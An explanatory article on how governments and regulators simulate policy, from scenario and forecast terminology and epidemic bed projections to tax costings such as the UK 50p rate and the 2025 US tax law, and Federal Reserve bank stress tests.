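# Simulating policy for regulators and publishing the odds of severe outcomes

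## What is a policy simulator, and how does a scenario differ from a forecast?

A policy simulator is a model that computes what would follow if a government or regulator adopted a given rule or measure. Finance ministries run one before they change a tax, bank supervisors before they set capital rules, and health ministries before they close schools. Most are computer programs, though a small one can fit on a sheet of paper. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British civil service's handbook on sound analysis, defines a model as a tool for studying or understanding part of the real world, which would also cover a weather model. A policy simulator differs in that one of its inputs, such as a tax rate, is something officials can set. Some runs end in bad outcomes, such as failed banks or full hospitals, and officials then have to decide what to tell the public and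 how to word it.

Every policy simulator has data, rules, behavioural assumptions and outputs. Suppose the data describe an invented city of a million people, where 1,000 residents caught an infection this week. Each infected person passes it to 1.5 others within a week, 2% of the infected need an intensive-care bed for about a week, and the city has 100 such beds. The rule under study is a ban on large gatherings, which would cut contacts between residents by 40% if everyone obeyed it. The behavioural assumption is that some people will disobey, so the ban achieves only half of this effect. Contacts therefore fall by 20%, and each infected person infects 1.2 others instead of 1.5.

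Without the ban, weekly infections after eight weeks reach 1,000 × 1.5⁸, about 25,600, and the city needs 513 intensive-care beds. With the ban, they reach 1,000 × 1.2⁸, about 4,300, and the city needs 86 beds, which it has. If everyone obeyed the ban, the weekly growth factor would fall from 1.5 to 0.9, the outbreak would shrink, and the city would need nine beds. The results therefore depend heavily on the behavioural response, meaning the change in what people or firms do because a rule has changed. This response is usually the hardest part to know in advance, since nobody has yet lived under the rule.

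The data are also less reliable than they look. Zelner, Riou and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic*, point out that epidemiologists estimate a reproduction number (the 1.5 in this example) from unreliable case reports because they can't observe it directly. For this reason the Government Analysis Function wants departments to keep an assumptions log that records each assumption, its reliability, its importance and who signed it off.

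### One event in four kinds of sentence

A modeller can describe the same event, the city running out of intensive-care beds, in four ways:

- Scenario: "The council bans large gatherings, many residents ignore the ban, and the city runs out of intensive-care beds within eight weeks."
- Projection: "If the ban achieves 40% of its intended effect, the city will need 127 beds in eight weeks and will run out."
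- Probabilistic projection: "If the council adopts the ban and the virus does not change, there is a 30% chance that the city will run out of beds in eight weeks, and a 70% chance that it will not."
- Forecast: "All things considered, we expect the city to run out of beds in eight weeks."

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a stated probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines such words carefully because governments act on them. Its *Annex I Glossary* states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A projection is what a model yields under stated assumptions, which the glossary notes may never come true. The projection of 127 beds, for example, does not predict how many residents will obey.

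A probabilistic projection gives a range of outcomes with a probability for each part of the range. To produce the 30% above, the modeller, who does not know how much of its intended effect the ban will achieve, treats every value between 40% and 60% as equally likely and runs the calculation many times, drawing a new value each time. The beds run out whenever the value drawn is below about 46%, which happens in roughly three runs out of ten. *Identifying uncertainties in scenarios and models of socio-ecological systems* (Rounsevell, Arneth and colleagues, 2021) describes the general method, in which the probabilities are conditional on the scenario's storyline. It is disputed whether anybody should put a probability on the storyline itself.

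A forecast drops the condition and states what is expected to happen. In the IPCC wording that California's utilities regulator reproduces in the CPUC's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, it is an estimate of the "actual evolution" of the climate. Both forecasts and probabilistic projections can carry a percentage. Turning a projection into a forecast requires judging how likely the council is to adopt the ban, whether the virus will mutate, and everything else the projection assumed. Someone can also make this much stronger claim without changing the number, simply by relabeling the projection. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when it is branded "most likely".

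Real projections of hospital demand look much like the invented one. *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models* (McCabe, Kont and colleagues, 2021) compared Covid-19 restrictions imposed on fixed dates with restrictions imposed whenever the number of intensive-care patients passed a threshold. It showed 100 simulated epidemics under each policy. With 1,500 beds available, demand exceeded supply in 50% of the runs with fixed dates and 70% of the runs with a threshold, though the shortages were shorter with the threshold. The median curves were nearly identical, so an official who received only the median would have seen little difference between the policies.

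### What a published range leaves out

A projection can be wrong because of chance, unknown parameters or a flaw in the model itself. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Defining and identifying uncertainty*, a guide for analysts in British government, illustrates these with a coin. The result of tossing a fair coin is a matter of chance, since the odds are known but the outcome is not. If the coin may be biased, the bias is an unknown parameter that only repeated tosses will reveal. If somebody swaps the coin for a weighted one, or steals it, the original calculation no longer applies. According to the toolkit, analysts can quantify the first two kinds of uncertainty, but can only reason about the likely effect of the third from similar cases.

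Chance matters most at the start of an epidemic. While few people are ill, one person who infects unusually many others can set the course of the outbreak. Zelner and colleagues note that the same pathogen, with the same average transmissibility, can therefore produce very different epidemics in two places. In the invented city, the unknown parameter is how far residents will obey the ban. If the ban achieves between 40% and 60% of its intended effect, the city needs between 57 and 127 beds, and a careful council would publish that range.

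If a more contagious variant arrives after four weeks and raises the 1.5 to 2, with the ban still at half its intended effect, the city needs 272 beds, more than double the top of the range. The range was too low because the model held infectiousness constant, not because the arithmetic was wrong.

Published ranges usually miss this kind of error because of how modellers make them. McCabe and colleagues show the standard method in three sets of ten runs. One set varies the parameters, another holds them fixed and lets chance operate, and the last does both and spreads much more widely than either. All thirty runs use versions of one epidemic model, and further runs with new parameter values or random draws would not add a mechanism missing from the program. The range is therefore conditional on the model being right, and modellers seldom state that condition next to the chart.

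Many ranges do not even account properly for uncertainty in the parameters. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) cites Imperial College London's 2020 projection of 510,000 deaths in the United Kingdom if the country did nothing against Covid-19. The modellers' range of 410,000 to 550,000 came from varying a single parameter. Saltelli and two co-authors had earlier varied both the mathematical relationships and the inputs in projections of how much land farmers will irrigate, and the estimates differed more than fivefold.

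Another partial remedy is to ask several teams. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, gives the same scenarios to many modelling groups and, as *Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports, requires a probabilistic projection from each. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* covers nearly 1.8 million of these projections. While the scenarios' assumptions held, a pooled projection that preserved the disagreement between models was consistently more reliable than any single model. But the scenarios stayed close to reality for only 22 weeks on average, until unanticipated variants broke the assumptions. Pooling reduces the effect of one team's odd equations much more than the effect of a wrong assumption given to every team.

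Rounsevell and colleagues observe that simple models based on observed trends can do well within the conditions modellers tuned them to, but do much worse in scenarios far from those trends. This matters more for disasters than for ordinary policy, because a severe outcome is nearly always far from the trend. The tail of a published range therefore deserves the least trust.

### The main families of model

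Microsimulation applies tax and benefit rules to each household in a representative sample and adds up the results. Each sampled household is weighted by the number of real households it represents, so the modeller can total the cost to the treasury and count the households that gain and lose. The simplest versions assume that nobody changes their behaviour, and even the better ones provide little information about knock-on effects on wages and prices.

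Whole-economy models are built to capture those knock-on effects. They represent households, firms, government and foreign trade as equations and solve them together. One common type calculates the prices at which supply equals demand in every market, with and without the policy, and compares the two results. Other types, which central banks favour, follow the economy quarter by quarter after a shock. To cover the whole economy, these models represent millions of different households as a few typical ones and leave out some mechanisms entirely. Saltelli and colleagues recall that heads of government were surprised when their economists admitted that the models, by design, could not have predicted the last recession.

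Most epidemic models descend from the work of Kermack and McKendrick, who divided a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R). Three equations move people from one group to the next:

dS/dt = −βSI/N
dI/dt = βSI/N − γI
dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person infects others when everyone is susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery. Their ratio, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number. The epidemic slows as S falls, but this effect is absent in the invented city because so few of its residents have been ill yet. Solving the equations gives one smooth curve, while a version that treats each infection as random gives a different curve on every run.

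A stress test calculates how an institution or system would fare in a severe scenario. The authority first writes the scenario, for example one in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third. The bank or its supervisor then works out the losses and how much capital would remain. The result is a capital surplus or shortfall under those conditions, not an estimate of how likely they are.

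Agent-based models simulate individuals, each with rules for how to act and react, instead of using equations for groups. Zelner and colleagues mention one that simulates every vehicle moving in a country. Such a model can produce traffic jams, panics or superspreading that averages would hide, but it is often difficult or impossible to fit to data. The families of models overlap (many epidemic models are agent-based), and detail doesn't guarantee accuracy in any of them. The US Department of Energy used a model with 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the model's size was irrelevant because a key quantity, the time water takes to seep down to the store, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

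### From the modeller to the public

A simulated number passes through several people before it reaches the newspapers, and they want different things from it. The modeller wants readers to take the number together with its assumptions. A scientific adviser, who has to explain it to people without the training, wants a statement that other experts will not soon disown. The official who commissioned the work wants to compare options before the decision is due, but the comparison often comes too late. *Modelling in Public Policy* (Wilson, Copeland and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2017 workshop hosted by the British energy regulator Ofgem, where participants noted that research can take longer than the time available for the decision.

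The minister has to choose and then defend the choice, and a single figure is more useful for that than a range. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* finds that policymakers and journalists commonly prefer a single best guess, and calls this understandable. A less innocent motive is that a minister can blame the model, and Saltelli and colleagues want modellers to refuse to help with this. The regulated firm, which often supplies the data, wants to know what the rule will cost and whether the firm will pass the test. Members of the public mostly want to know what to do, such as whether to cancel a wedding, move their savings or leave their home.

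What decision-makers want from models also changes over time. In Israel, according to *The role of models in the covid-19 pandemic*, they first asked for scenarios that set broad limits, then for accurate estimates of the present, and only later for the effects of particular measures. Modellers do not always hear about such changes directly. In *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface* (McCabe and Donnelly, 2021), British modellers said that they often communicated with decision-makers through a secretariat, and that they sent more information than they got back.

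People summarizing a projection can easily drop its condition. If they shorten "If the ban achieves 40% of its intended effect, the city will need 127 beds" to "127 beds", they unintentionally turn the projection into a forecast. They tend to drop the range too. Participants in the Ofgem workshop complained that averages and single figures frequently replace any treatment of uncertainty and lead decision-makers to think the results are more precise than they are.

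Suppose the council has two results: a 30% chance of running out of beds, and a run with a new variant that shows a need for 272 beds but has no probability attached. It must decide whether to publish both, only the first, or neither. Official guidance gives reasons to take the variant run seriously. The IPCC's *AR6 SYR Annex I* calls such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" and justifies considering them by the size of their consequences, even where they are not the most likely result. But there are also official grounds for silence. The Government Analysis Function asks departments to publish a list of their most important models every year, but lets them omit a model if people might change their behaviour on learning of it and the likely harm outweighs the benefit. Residents who hear "272 beds" might stay away from the hospital and leave beds unused, or they might rush there with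 minor symptoms.

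## How do governments simulate a tax change before making it?

A tax change is one of the easier measures to simulate, because the law sets what each household owes and the tax office already has records of what most people earn. Microsimulation therefore estimates what households would owe well. It is harder to estimate how people will react to the new tax and how their reactions will affect the economy. Official economists in Washington disagreed by about $1.5 trillion over a single law because they estimated these effects differently.

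### From a household survey to a budget figure

British modellers start from the Family Resources Survey, which continuously surveys a representative sample of private households. Too few rich households take part, and people under-report their benefits, investment income and earnings from self-employment, so modellers correct the data before using it. *HMT: Policy Engine UK*, an official record of a trial at HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, describes how the free, open-source model PolicyEngine makes these corrections.

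Modellers correct the survey mainly by changing the weights. Suppose 10,000 surveyed households represent 28 million real ones, so each has a weight of 2,800. If 20 of them report incomes above £150,000, the model contains 56,000 such households. If tax records show 140,000, the modeller raises the weight of those 20 to 7,000 and lowers the other weights slightly to keep the total at 28 million. PolicyEngine has to match many official totals at once, for age groups, incomes, taxes and benefits. It adds up the gaps between the survey's totals and the official ones, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the sum.

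If PolicyEngine only reweighted the survey, 20 households would represent the top of the income distribution. It therefore also duplicates the survey and gives the copies new incomes from a machine-learning model trained on tax records. The copies start with a weight of zero and gain weight only as far as they help match the official totals.

Survey data are usually a few years old, so the modeller next adjusts incomes and benefits to the levels expected in the year the policy would begin. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's welfare ministry, does this with its own Policy Simulation Model, using benefit forecasts, economic assumptions and population projections (DWP, 2023). A wrong wage forecast will therefore distort the costing even if the model applies every tax rule correctly.

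Programmers then write the tax and benefit rules as code. In an example from PolicyEngine's documentation, a single person who earns £40,000 owes £5,486 in income tax, which is nothing on the first £12,570 and 20% of the rest. If the government raised the 20% rate to 21%, this person would owe £274 more. Because the person's household has a weight of 2,800, that adds about £768,000 to the revenue estimate. The model applies the old and new rules to every household and adds up the weighted differences.

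The same run shows who gains and who loses. Modellers sort households by income, usually into tenths, and report the average change for each group, along with changes in poverty and inequality. To measure work incentives, they raise each worker's earnings slightly and recalculate taxes and benefits. A worker who pays 28% of an extra pound in tax and social insurance, and then loses benefits worth 55% of the remaining 72p, keeps about 32p. A low-paid worker can therefore lose a larger share of an extra pound than a millionaire does, which is hard to see from the published rates.

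Several British teams run such models. Outsiders cannot use the Treasury's model, IGOTM, or the welfare ministry's, which has been in use for at least 20 years. Researchers at the University of Essex maintain UKMOD, which is free to download with its data. UKMOD's list of users includes the Scottish and Welsh Governments and the House of Commons Library. UKMOD's results are comparable with those of EUROMOD, the European Commission's model of the tax and benefit systems of all 27 EU countries.

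PolicyEngine is open to anyone as well. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, is paying to improve it, partly because most other models are proprietary or expensive. The Treasury said in December 2024 that it was still exploring PolicyEngine and did not currently use it. Its analysts had compared the model with IGOTM. Almost 60% of the figures for National Insurance, a payroll tax, agreed to within 0.5%. The income tax figures matched less well, probably because the analysts struggled to find equivalent variables to compare. Two models of the same tax law can therefore disagree even before accounting for changes in people's behaviour.

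### How taxpayers respond

All of these results are static, meaning that they are calculated as if everyone earned the same under the new rules as under the old. Costings normally also account for changes in behaviour. British costings include direct behavioural effects on the tax in question and on closely related taxes (HM Treasury, 2010). For taxes on high incomes, economists usually summarize these effects in one number, the elasticity of taxable income. This is the percentage by which taxable income rises when the share of an extra pound that taxpayers keep rises by 1%.

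If the top rate goes from 40% to 50%, for example, taxpayers keep 50p of an extra pound instead of 60p, a fall of 16.7%. With an elasticity of 0.35, their taxable income falls by just under 6%. The same elasticity covers a surgeon who retires early, a banker who moves to Geneva and a consultant who pays herself through a company. A government can lower the elasticity by closing the loophole the consultant uses, so an estimate from one decade may be wrong for the next.

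The elasticity also determines the top rate that raises the most money. Suppose the rate t applies to income above a threshold k, and the people above the threshold earn m on average. If the government raises t by a small amount Δ and nobody responds, it collects an extra Δ × (m − k) from each of them. But each person's taxable income also falls by e × m × Δ/(1 − t), where e is the elasticity, and the government loses t times that amount. Revenue peaks when the gain and the loss are equal:

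m − k = e × m × t/(1 − t)

If a stands for m/(m − k), this simplifies to:

t = 1/(1 + a × e)

The parameter a describes how far top incomes stretch above the threshold. It is 1.5 when the average top income is three times the threshold, and higher when top incomes bunch closer to it. With a = 1.5, the revenue-maximising rate is 73% for an elasticity of 0.25, 60% for 0.45, and 53% for 0.6. Economists have defended all three elasticities, so even those who agree on the formula can differ by 20 percentage points on the rate. That rate includes every tax on the extra pound, including payroll taxes. A government that cares at all about top earners' welfare would want a rate below the revenue-maximising one.

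### The British top rate

Britain introduced a 50% rate on incomes above £150,000 in April 2010, up from 40%. *The additional rate of income tax*, by the independent Office for Budget Responsibility, recounts how officials costed the change. They expected 300,000 people to owe an extra £7.5 billion if nobody changed their behaviour. With an elasticity of 0.35, they expected £4.9 billion of this to be lost to changes in behaviour, leaving £2.6 billion. These figures also give a rough value for *a*. An extra £7.5 billion at 10p in the pound implies £75 billion of income above the threshold, or £250,000 per person. The average income of those affected was therefore about £400,000. Dividing this by the £250,000 above the threshold gives an *a* of 1.6.

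In 2012 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), examined the first year of tax returns under the new 50% rate. People with incomes above £150,000 had declared £87 billion, down from £116 billion the year before, according to the BBC's *Budget 2012* (2012). HMRC estimated with its model that they would have declared around £107 billion if the rate had stayed at 40%. Much of the fall occurred because the government had announced the new rate a year in advance, and taxpayers had brought forward at least £16 billion of income to pay 40% on it. The original costing did not account for this. HMRC could not cleanly separate the income people had moved from the income that was permanently lost, because the two look the same in a single year of returns.

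The chancellor, George Osborne, then cut the rate to 45% from April 2013. Paul Johnson's *Opening remarks* (2012), a briefing by the director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute, puts the static cost, which assumes no change in taxpayers' behaviour, at £3 billion a year. The government expected to recover £2.9 billion of this as top earners declared more income, so the published cost was £100 million. That estimate relied on an elasticity of 0.45, which the OBR endorsed as "reasonable and central".

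At that elasticity, the OBR estimated that income tax would raise the most revenue at a rate of about 48%, so the cut took Britain from just above the peak to just below it. The formula, with a = 1.6, gives 58%, but that is for all taxes combined. In 2012 employers paid National Insurance of 13.8% on top of high salaries and employees paid another 2%, so someone on the 50% income tax rate faced a combined rate of about 58% of what the employer spent. The formula's peak therefore corresponds to an income tax rate of about 50%, which is within about two points of the OBR's estimate.

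The published cost was nevertheless fragile. Johnson pointed out that the government knew the £3 billion reasonably well but had estimated the £2.9 billion with great uncertainty. When two large numbers nearly cancel, a modest error in either can be many times the size of the difference. IFS's *50p tax* shows how much depended on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of taxable income | Annual effect of cutting the rate from 50% to 45% |
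|---|---|
| 0.35 | Costs about £700 million |
| 0.45 | Costs about £100 million |
| 0.55 | Raises money |

The IFS considered all three values to be within the range of uncertainty. There was also reason to think the cut would cost more than the central estimate, because HMRC had measured the response to a tax increase, and the response to a cut may be weaker. Someone who has paid an accountant to set up a way around the 50% rate may well keep using it at 45%.

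Receipts from these taxpayers rose by £8 billion in the first year of the lower rate, and in 2016 Osborne presented this as proof that the critics were wrong. Full Fact rejected that conclusion in *Did cutting the 50p rate of tax raise £8 billion?*, because people had delayed income to pay the lower rate. The OBR had forecast that about £6.25 billion of income would move into that year for this reason.

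### Rival scores of the 2025 American tax law

American officials divide the work differently, into conventional and dynamic estimates. A conventional estimate includes behavioural responses but holds the size of the economy fixed. A dynamic estimate lets the economy grow or shrink in response to the law, and counts the resulting changes in revenue and interest payments. The distinction became important with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, which made many of President Trump's 2017 tax cuts permanent, added new ones and reduced some spending.

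The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the law's conventional cost at $3.4 trillion over ten years. That is $4.5 trillion of lost revenue minus $1.1 trillion of lower spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025). The baseline was existing law, under which many of the 2017 tax cuts would have expired. CBO also compared the law with a future in which those cuts continued, and on that baseline the law reduced deficits by $366 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*. The two estimates use the same predictions about what would happen under the law and differ by more than $3.7 trillion because their baselines differ.

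Dynamic estimates differed even when they shared a baseline. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, collected eight of them in *CEA's Fantastical Economic Assumptions* (June 2025). CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* covered CBO's later score of the enacted law. The White House's own economists, the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), analysed the enacted law in *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026). The table below adds the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours lower taxes, and leaves out interest on the debt.

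| Estimator | What it scored | Ten-year cost before growth | Ten-year cost after growth | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | Enacted law | $3.4 trillion | $3.1 trillion | +0.7% on average |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | Tax provisions of the House bill | $3.8 trillion | $3.7 trillion | +0.2% in 2030–2034 |
| Tax Foundation | Main tax provisions of the enacted law | $5.2 trillion | $4.3 trillion | +0.7% in the long run |
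| White House | Enacted law | $3.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion | +2.4% to 2.7% after ten years |

The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates tax provisions for Congress, scored only the tax side of an earlier bill, but CBO (2026) reports that it and the committee found similar effects on the supply of labour. In May 2026 the committee estimated that the enacted tax provisions would cost nearly $4.5 trillion over ten years (Glover, 2026, *JCT Estimates '25 Budget Bill Will Cost $4.5T Over Decade*).

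The White House is the outlier, though not mainly because of how it modelled business taxes. Its economists calculated the user cost of capital, which is the return an investment must earn to be worth making. One provision lets firms deduct the full price of equipment immediately. Under the old rule, they spread the deduction over several years, which made it worth only 85% as much. With a combined tax rate of 25.3%, the tax part of the user cost is (1 − 0.253 × 0.85)/(1 − 0.253), or 1.051, under the old rule and exactly 1 under the new one. The user cost of equipment therefore falls by 4.8%. The White House assumed an elasticity of −1, so corporate investment in equipment rises by 4.8%, which eventually raises GDP by 0.18%. Together, the business provisions raise GDP by 0.7% to 1.0% after ten years.

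Most of the gap comes from the tax cuts for households. The White House estimated that if the 2017 cuts had expired, GDP would have been about 4% lower after four years, with 6.1 million fewer jobs. Much of the growth it credits to the law therefore comes from avoiding a recession, which CBO's baseline did not include.

The two teams also disagree about how long a boost to spending lasts. The White House assumed that households spend 40 cents of each extra dollar, within the range of 32 to 51 cents that CBO used for most of the law's effects on household resources. But CBO expects the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates when demand pushes up prices. CBO estimates that an extra dollar of demand adds 97 cents to output in the first quarter, but that the effect turns negative in the fourth quarter. After two years the total is 50 cents, with a range of 17 to 83 cents.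 The White House projected that the permanent household tax cuts would still be raising GDP by 3.3% to 3.8% in the fourth year.

By the tenth year this effect has fallen to 1.7%, which the White House attributes to people working more. CBO projects that the whole law will raise the supply of labour by an average of 0.4%. Labour has a weight of 0.6 in CBO's growth model, so the increase directly adds only about 0.24% to output.

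The other large difference is how the models treat government debt. In CBO's model, each percentage point the law adds to the ratio of debt to GDP raises the economy's underlying interest rate by 0.015 percentage points. Higher rates discourage private investment and make government debt more expensive. CBO estimates that growth from the law will save the government $280 billion by 2034 but higher interest rates will cost it $405 billion, so the law's effects on the economy make it more expensive overall. CRFB objects that the White House left out the harm from rising debt, which the Tax Foundation also left out. The White House did test a scenario with interest rates 0.7 percentage points higher, but it treated the increase as an outside shock rather than a consequence of the law.

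CBO's estimate is more credible than the Council of Economic Advisers'. According to CRFB, the other modellers expected the bill to raise GDP in 2028 by between 0.1% and 1.3%, while the Council's *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) put the gain after four years at 4.6% to 4.9%. The Council's figure would require more than a percentage point of extra growth every year, which should be visible in the national accounts well before the end of the decade.

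### How past costings have turned out

Later receipts alone can't show whether a costing was right, because nobody observes what the government would have collected without the change. The White House argues that critics of the 2017 tax cuts were wrong because revenue in 2024, after inflation, matched what CBO had forecast without them. But those years also included a pandemic, huge emergency spending and a surge in prices. Like Osborne's £8 billion, the comparison wrongly credits the tax cuts with the effects of everything else that happened.

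A proper check means re-estimating the behavioural response with better data. When the OBR did this for the British 50% rate, the expected yield for 2012–13 fell from £2.7 billion to £0.6 billion. The figures are not quite comparable, since the later one measures the cost of returning to 40%, but nearly all of the revision came from the higher elasticity. The income subject to the tax had barely changed, so the microsimulation had been about right and the behavioural assumption badly wrong.

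Such checks are rare for individual measures. Parliament requires the OBR to review its forecasts every year. The OBR's *Do you check how well your forecasts have performed?* describes how it divides the errors among data revisions, later policy changes, unexpected economic events and other causes. These reviews can show whether official forecasts as a whole are too optimistic, but they reveal little about any one tax. The OBR did re-examine 19 measures against tax avoidance and similar problems, announced between 2012 and 2016. The OBR's *Evaluation of HMRC anti-avoidance and operational measures* explains why these are especially hard to cost. The measures target money that the tax authority has never collected, so the data are poor, and the yield tends to shrink as taxpayers find ways around them.

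The OBR now also publishes a rating of how uncertain each certified costing is, with more detail on the most uncertain ones, as it said of its November 2023 forecast. Taxes on assets are among those that are difficult to cost. City AM's *OBR warns higher taxes could hit growth 'by more than expected'* reports the OBR's warning that revenue from capital gains tax depends heavily on behaviour and volatile asset prices. An investor can often put off the tax for years by not selling, an option most employees do not have with their salaries.

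## How does an imagined recession set the capital a bank must hold?

Every year, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises America's largest banks, calculates how much capital each would lose in an imagined recession. The result normally goes straight into a formula for how much capital the bank must hold, whereas a tax costing informs a budget but leaves ministers free to choose any rate. Changing one equation in the Fed's simulation can be worth billions of dollars to a bank's shareholders, so banks and officials spent nearly two years fighting over who may see the equations.

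Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. A bank that has lent out $100 and owes its depositors $90 has $10 of capital, so it can lose $10 and still repay the depositors in full. Supervisors measure capital against the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. Their main measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, or capital ratio for short, which counts only common shares, retained profits and similar funds as capital. A bank with $60 billion of such capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12%.

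### Writing the recession

The Fed's economists begin with quarterly paths for unemployment, output, prices and interest rates over a little more than two years. The Federal Reserve (2026) set the main figures for its last two severe scenarios side by side:

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in GDP | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
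| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | Falls to 1.0% | Falls to 2.3% |

Like most scenarios, these have no probability attached, and in February the Federal Reserve (2026) warned against taking the final 2026 version as a prediction. The Fed also writes a milder baseline scenario. The Fed's *Review of Comments* describes the baseline proposed for 2026 as similar to the consensus of outside forecasters.

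The severe scenario is deliberately harsher in good times. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who used to run its bank supervision, explains the design in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Unemployment must peak at 10% or more, so it has to rise by at least 5.5 points if it starts at 4.5%, but by only three if it starts at 7%. Few borrowers miss payments at the top of a boom, so a model fitted to those months would underestimate how many will default in a recession.

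Officials disagreed about how severe the 2026 scenario was. The Federal Reserve (2026) called it about as severe as the previous one, while Barr, in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), had placed the draft at the low end of past tests. Its severity depends on the bank, because GDP falls much less than in the 2025 scenario but the property crash is worse, which matters for a bank that has lent heavily against offices.

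### From unemployment to losses

For each type of loan, the loss is roughly the product of three numbers:

loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of mortgages. In the scenario, 6% of them default because borrowers lose their jobs, and the bank loses a quarter of what it is owed on each because it has to sell the houses in a falling market. The loss is 0.06 × 0.25 × $10 billion, or $150 million, which is 1.5% of the portfolio. Credit card debt isn't secured by a house, so the bank recovers less. If 19% of it defaults and the bank recovers only a tenth, the loss rate is 17.1%. The amount owed can also grow before a default, since a struggling company tends to borrow whatever remains on its credit line.

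The defaults and recoveries in this example are invented, but both loss rates match the averages in the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), published in June. The 32 banks in the test would lose $625 billion on loans, including $203 billion on credit cards and $158 billion on loans to businesses. Mortgages, which were at the centre of the 2008 crisis, account for only $22.5 billion. Losses on trading, securities and other items bring the total to $708 billion.

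Banks also keep earning during a recession. The Fed projected that over the nine quarters of the test, the 32 banks would earn $719 billion after running costs but before losses. They would set aside $635 billion for bad loans, slightly more than the loan losses themselves, and lose $83 billion elsewhere. That would leave a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion, almost nothing for banks of this size.

Their combined capital ratio would still fall from 12.8% to 11.2% by the fourth quarter before recovering to 12.7% at the end, because the losses come early while the income builds up over the whole period. The capital requirement depends on the lowest point, since a bank that runs out of capital in the fourth quarter can't wait for profits from the ninth.

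Results for individual banks show how much depends on income:

| Bank | Loan loss rate | Income before losses | Set aside for bad loans | Starting capital ratio | Lowest capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrony | 20.7% | $25.5 billion | $16.7 billion | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Capital One | 17.1% | $64.8 billion | $78.3 billion | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| First Citizens | 8.6% | $6.5 billion | $14.5 billion | 11.2% | 6.7% |
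| JPMorgan Chase | 6.7% | $118.6 billion | $95.0 billion | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| Charles Schwab | 0.7% | $17.4 billion | $1.7 billion | 30.4% | 32.2% |

Synchrony, a credit card lender, has the highest loss rate of all 32 banks, but its capital ratio barely falls because its income more than covers the losses. First Citizens has less than half that loss rate, yet its ratio falls by 4.5 percentage points. An equation that overestimates income can therefore make a bank look safer than it is, just as one that underestimates defaults can.

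Income also explains why the 2026 result was slightly better than in 2025, when the combined ratio fell by 1.8 points. According to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026), higher projected loan losses and smaller gains on bonds each took 0.2 points off the result. Higher net interest income, which is what banks earn on loans and securities minus what they pay on deposits and other borrowing, added 0.5 points. It was higher partly because interest rates fall less in the new scenario, and partly because the Fed's models project higher income in a recession for banks that have recently earned more. That projection may be too high if the recent income came from rapid lending to customers who would be the first to default. The Federal Reserve (2026) also notes that the two years are not fully comparable, because some smaller banks take the test every other year and only 22 banks took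 it in 2025.

### From the lowest ratio to the buffer

The Fed turns each bank's result into a stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of a minimum capital ratio of 4.5%. The buffer is the fall in the bank's ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, and is at least 2.5%.

Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls from 12.0% to 9.2% in the test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.4% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 2.8 + 0.4, or 3.2%. Added to the 4.5% minimum, this means the bank must keep its ratio at 7.7% or above. The very largest banks must also add a surcharge. A bank that falls below its total can stay open, but it faces limits on payments to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains.

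If the Fed's model were one point more lenient, the same bank's capital ratio would fall only to 10.2%. The formula would give 1.8 + 0.4, or 2.2%, so the buffer would be set at the 2.5% floor, and an even more lenient model would not lower it further. The bank's requirement would fall by 0.7 points. With $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it could pay out or lend against another $3.5 billion.

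In the June 2026 results, capital ratios fell by less than 2.5 points at 20 of the 32 banks. Adding dividends would lift some of these banks above the floor, but for many the floor would set the buffer, and the model's exact output would make no difference. The model matters most for the other 12, which include Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Capital One and the American arms of several foreign banks.

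### How the test became a lawsuit

American officials ran the first test in 2009, during the financial crisis, to find out which of the 19 most important banks needed more capital. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, recalls that ten needed a total of $75 billion, and that nine of those ten raised private money within six months. He credits the published results with helping to restore confidence, though the government had also promised to provide capital if investors would not.

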